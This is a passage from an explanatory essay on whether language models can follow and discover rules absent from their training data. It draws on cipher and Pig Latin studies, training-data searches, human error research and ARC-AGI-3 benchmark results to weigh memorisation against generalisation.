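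The gap came back when the tasks got harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 again sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Still, o1's success shows that the 2023 failures on rare tasks weren't a permanent limit of language models. It doesn't prove that GPT-4 had the same ability, because OpenAI trained the two models differently.

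### Whether success is only interpolation

Models can't memorise every possible trigger-word rule. With 20,000 common words, there are about 4 × 10⁸ ways to pick one word to turn a reply style on and another to turn it off. With 1,000 possible reply styles, that makes 4 × 10¹¹ rules. At 20 tokens each, writing them all down would take 8 trillion tokens, a sizeable part of the tens of trillions that developers use to train a large model. If a user sets up two such rules at once, there are roughly 10²³ combinations, far more than any training set could contain, so a model that follows a randomly chosen combination almost certainly hasn't memorised it.

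A sceptic could reasonably reply that the model succeeded by interpolation, which means filling gaps between familiar cases. Its training text surely contains plenty of games and stories with the form "when I say X, do Y", such as Simon Says, spies' code words and hypnotists' commands, and computer programs are full of if-then rules. The model may have learned a template from these examples and put "marmalade" and "granite" in the empty slots.

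Models may well follow new rules by filling in a template learned in training, but a template that works with almost any words and reply styles is a general rule with variables. A person who follows the marmalade rule may be using something similar. Even if this counts as interpolation, the model is still applying a rule absent from its training text, which the sceptical argument denies is possible. It is unclear how far models can move from the template. For instance, training on checkable rules has improved performance more clearly on similar new rules than on unfamiliar ones.

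McCoy and colleagues invented a variant of Pig Latin called Boar Etruscan, which adds "uv" to the end of each word instead of "ay". GPT-4 translated 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan. The drop suggests that familiarity matters a great deal. But a system that could only repeat translations it had seen should have scored about 0% on Boar Etruscan, because the language didn't exist before the experiment. GPT-4 could evidently change one part of a familiar procedure, though not reliably.

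#### Measuring how new a rule is

For models with public training data, researchers can search for a rule instead of guessing whether it is there. A search for the marmalade rule could look for three things:

- the exact sentence
- either trigger word used as a signal
- any rule in which one phrase starts a way of speaking and another ends it

The first search would probably find nothing and the third many examples. A tester could then create rules with different numbers of close matches and check whether accuracy rises with the number, as McCoy and colleagues did for Pig Latin. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-4's training data, so they searched public collections as a substitute. They found 68 texts with the most common variant and 8 with the rarest, and GPT-4 did better with the more common variants.

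*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examines the hidden states inside Olmo-3-7B, an open model, when a paragraph begins with "Okay". For each hidden state, the researchers found the most similar ones in a reference collection and counted how many came from written-out reasoning. In mathematics answers, the share was 100% at "Okay" and still 77% after another 255 tokens, compared with 57% to 61% after random paragraph openings. In web text, the effect was brief. "Okay" thus seems to accompany a lasting change in how the model writes mathematics answers, a little like a trigger word that no user defined. Researchers can investigate where such a cue came from because the model's training documents are available.

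Text searches can miss paraphrases and translations. They also need the post-training data, which may contain many artificially generated rules. The ARC Prize Foundation uses a different test of novelty for its games. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. By this test, "After 'teapot', answer in French until 'lantern'" would hardly count as different from the marmalade rule, because nearly the same program could handle both. Success with thousands of such rules would therefore be less impressive than it sounds.

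Even a test with secret questions may not show that a model can generalise, because a model trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles could solve a new one without much adaptation. While solving an older ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the puzzle's numbers by the correct colours, although the prompt hadn't said which colour each number stood for. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

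### Ability and performance

A model's performance on a particular test can fall short of its ability, meaning what it could do under suitable conditions. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol plays the same puzzle game in two set-ups. No leading model had got past the first level with the official software. With OpenAI's software, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted long conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Its weights hadn't changed, so the earlier result had understated its ability.

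Outside help can also make a model look more able than it is. In tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed using some of the public games, so it could read the screen and choose sensible moves when given a good strategy. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software, which suggests that much of the ability came from the strategy. For the marmalade rule, keeping the full transcript would be fair help, but software that announced "you are now in question mode" before each reply would do part of the task for the model.

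A trained habit can also keep a model from acting on a new rule it partly understands. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested agents on a chess variant that uses the normal notation but gives captures very different consequences. The agents sometimes identified a move as unsafe under the new rules and then played it anyway. An agent that recognises the danger has learned something about the new rule, even if its moves still follow ordinary chess. This resembles GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic in base 9.

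### Comparisons with people

People also have trouble suppressing habits. In John Ridley Stroop's 1935 experiment, students took an average of 63 seconds to name the colours of 100 patches, but 110 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 words that spelled other colours, because they couldn't easily stop reading the words. This difficulty doesn't show that the students could only repeat what they had learned at school.

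Forgetting to act on a rule is common too. In 2003 Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes reviewed incident reports from airline crews and found 75 that described a memory failure. In 74 of them, someone forgot to do something they had intended to do, and in the other, someone forgot a piece of information. These numbers don't measure how often pilots forget things, but they do show that highly trained people can know a procedure and still fail to carry it out at the right moment. Even the people who wrote the reference answers for *MMMT-IF* missed some instructions in long conversations.

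People also reason better about familiar material. In a psychological test called the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether an if-then rule holds. They do much better when the rule is about the legal drinking age than when it is about letters and numbers. Poor performance with unfamiliar material is therefore not unique to language models.

The comparison with people is imperfect. Stroop's students mostly slowed down, whereas a chatbot without written reasoning can't take longer over a difficult word. Reasoning models are more like the students, since o1 wrote more for some rare tasks. A chatbot also rereads the transcript for every reply. A person who read the marmalade rule from a card before every sentence would presumably forget it less often, so forgetting is a weaker explanation for a chatbot's mistakes than for a person's.

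Models and people can also make different errors. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared 39 models on two kinds of memory interference. OpenAI's o1 ranked first at remembering early information despite later distractions, but 35th at recalling the latest information despite earlier versions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, cites evidence that people and AI systems find different tasks difficult. It suggests that models rely on surface features when they fail at tasks people find easy. That is possible, but differences in skills and training experiences could also explain the mismatch. Human mistakes show that failing at a rule doesn't prove an inability to generalise, but they don't show that models and people fail for the same reasons.

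### ARC-AGI-3: rules that nobody states

With the marmalade rule, the model is told exactly what to do, whereas in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and has to work out from the results what each action does. The games contain no words or numbers, and their designers tried to avoid similarities with existing games.

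The score depends on how efficiently a model plays. If a model completes a level in *a* actions and the human benchmark is *h* actions, it scores

(h / a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the human benchmark. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and levels that the model doesn't complete score zero.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps earlier reasoning |
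|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Not reported |

Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models that the ARC Prize Foundation tested in March. The scoring formula alone doesn't explain such low results, because completing only the easy first level of a five-level game at the human pace would have earned 6.7%.

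Six months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down the rules it discovered and invented a shorthand for tracking each game. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so the finer details need some caution. The November scores for the two newest models come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

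ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, so a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

These results are strong evidence that language models can learn rules they haven't seen. The secret games were deliberately unlike the public examples, and the models had no instructions to match with a familiar template. However, developers may have trained their models on many similar puzzle games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the competition for specially designed systems with a score of 72.56%, which shows how much targeted preparation can achieve.

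Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, accepted that Astra was impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that "THE key question" was how robustly it could build models of new environments, and he expected it to have problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. This objection is narrower than the claim that models only reproduce patterns, because it concerns how widely the ability applies, which further tests could answer.

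Discovering a rule and following a stated one are also different abilities. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, but it nearly always followed the stated rules in StateTrack-Bench. It would probably have followed the marmalade rule too, despite its ARC-AGI-3 score. A model that is good at discovering rules may still misunderstand a user. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wants. Such a model might learn a new game without help and still mistake a request for a marmalade recipe for the trigger.

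### What different patterns of failure would show

The sceptical argument would be most persuasive if every model failed at new trigger-word rules. A tester would first have to rule out other causes by trying several wordings, allowing written reasoning and checking that the models could follow equally complex familiar rules. Even then, the result would apply only to the models of that date. All four leading models failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but newer ones did well within six months. If better models still failed, even after training on similar rules, that would be much better evidence of a lasting limit.

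If only weak models failed, learning from text prediction couldn't by itself explain the failures, because strong models learn that way too. Differences in size, post-training or written reasoning would be more likely causes. The tester could compare models that differ in only one of these.

Rare, apparently random errors would suggest that the model has learned the rule but follows it unreliably. Suppose a model that hadn't learned the rule had an independent 20% chance of answering entirely in questions each time. Its chance of getting at least 49 out of 50 replies right would be less than one in 10³². The small networks in the flip-flop experiments made rare errors of this sort. Such errors could make a chatbot unsuitable for some jobs even if it had learned the rule.

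If a model failed only when a rule went against its strong habits, that would suggest it can connect a new trigger to a behaviour but can't always suppress its usual one. For example, it might switch to a formal tone after "marmalade" but keep making statements when it should ask questions. Behaviours that go against habit are often rare in training text too, so the tester would need to separate the effect of habit from the effect of rarity. Writing code without comments goes against a model's habit but is a common request, while becoming polite after the word "flurbish" is an unusual rule that requires ordinary behaviour. If models fail mainly at requests like the first, habit is the better explanation, but if they fail mainly at rules like the second, the sceptics are closer to the truth.
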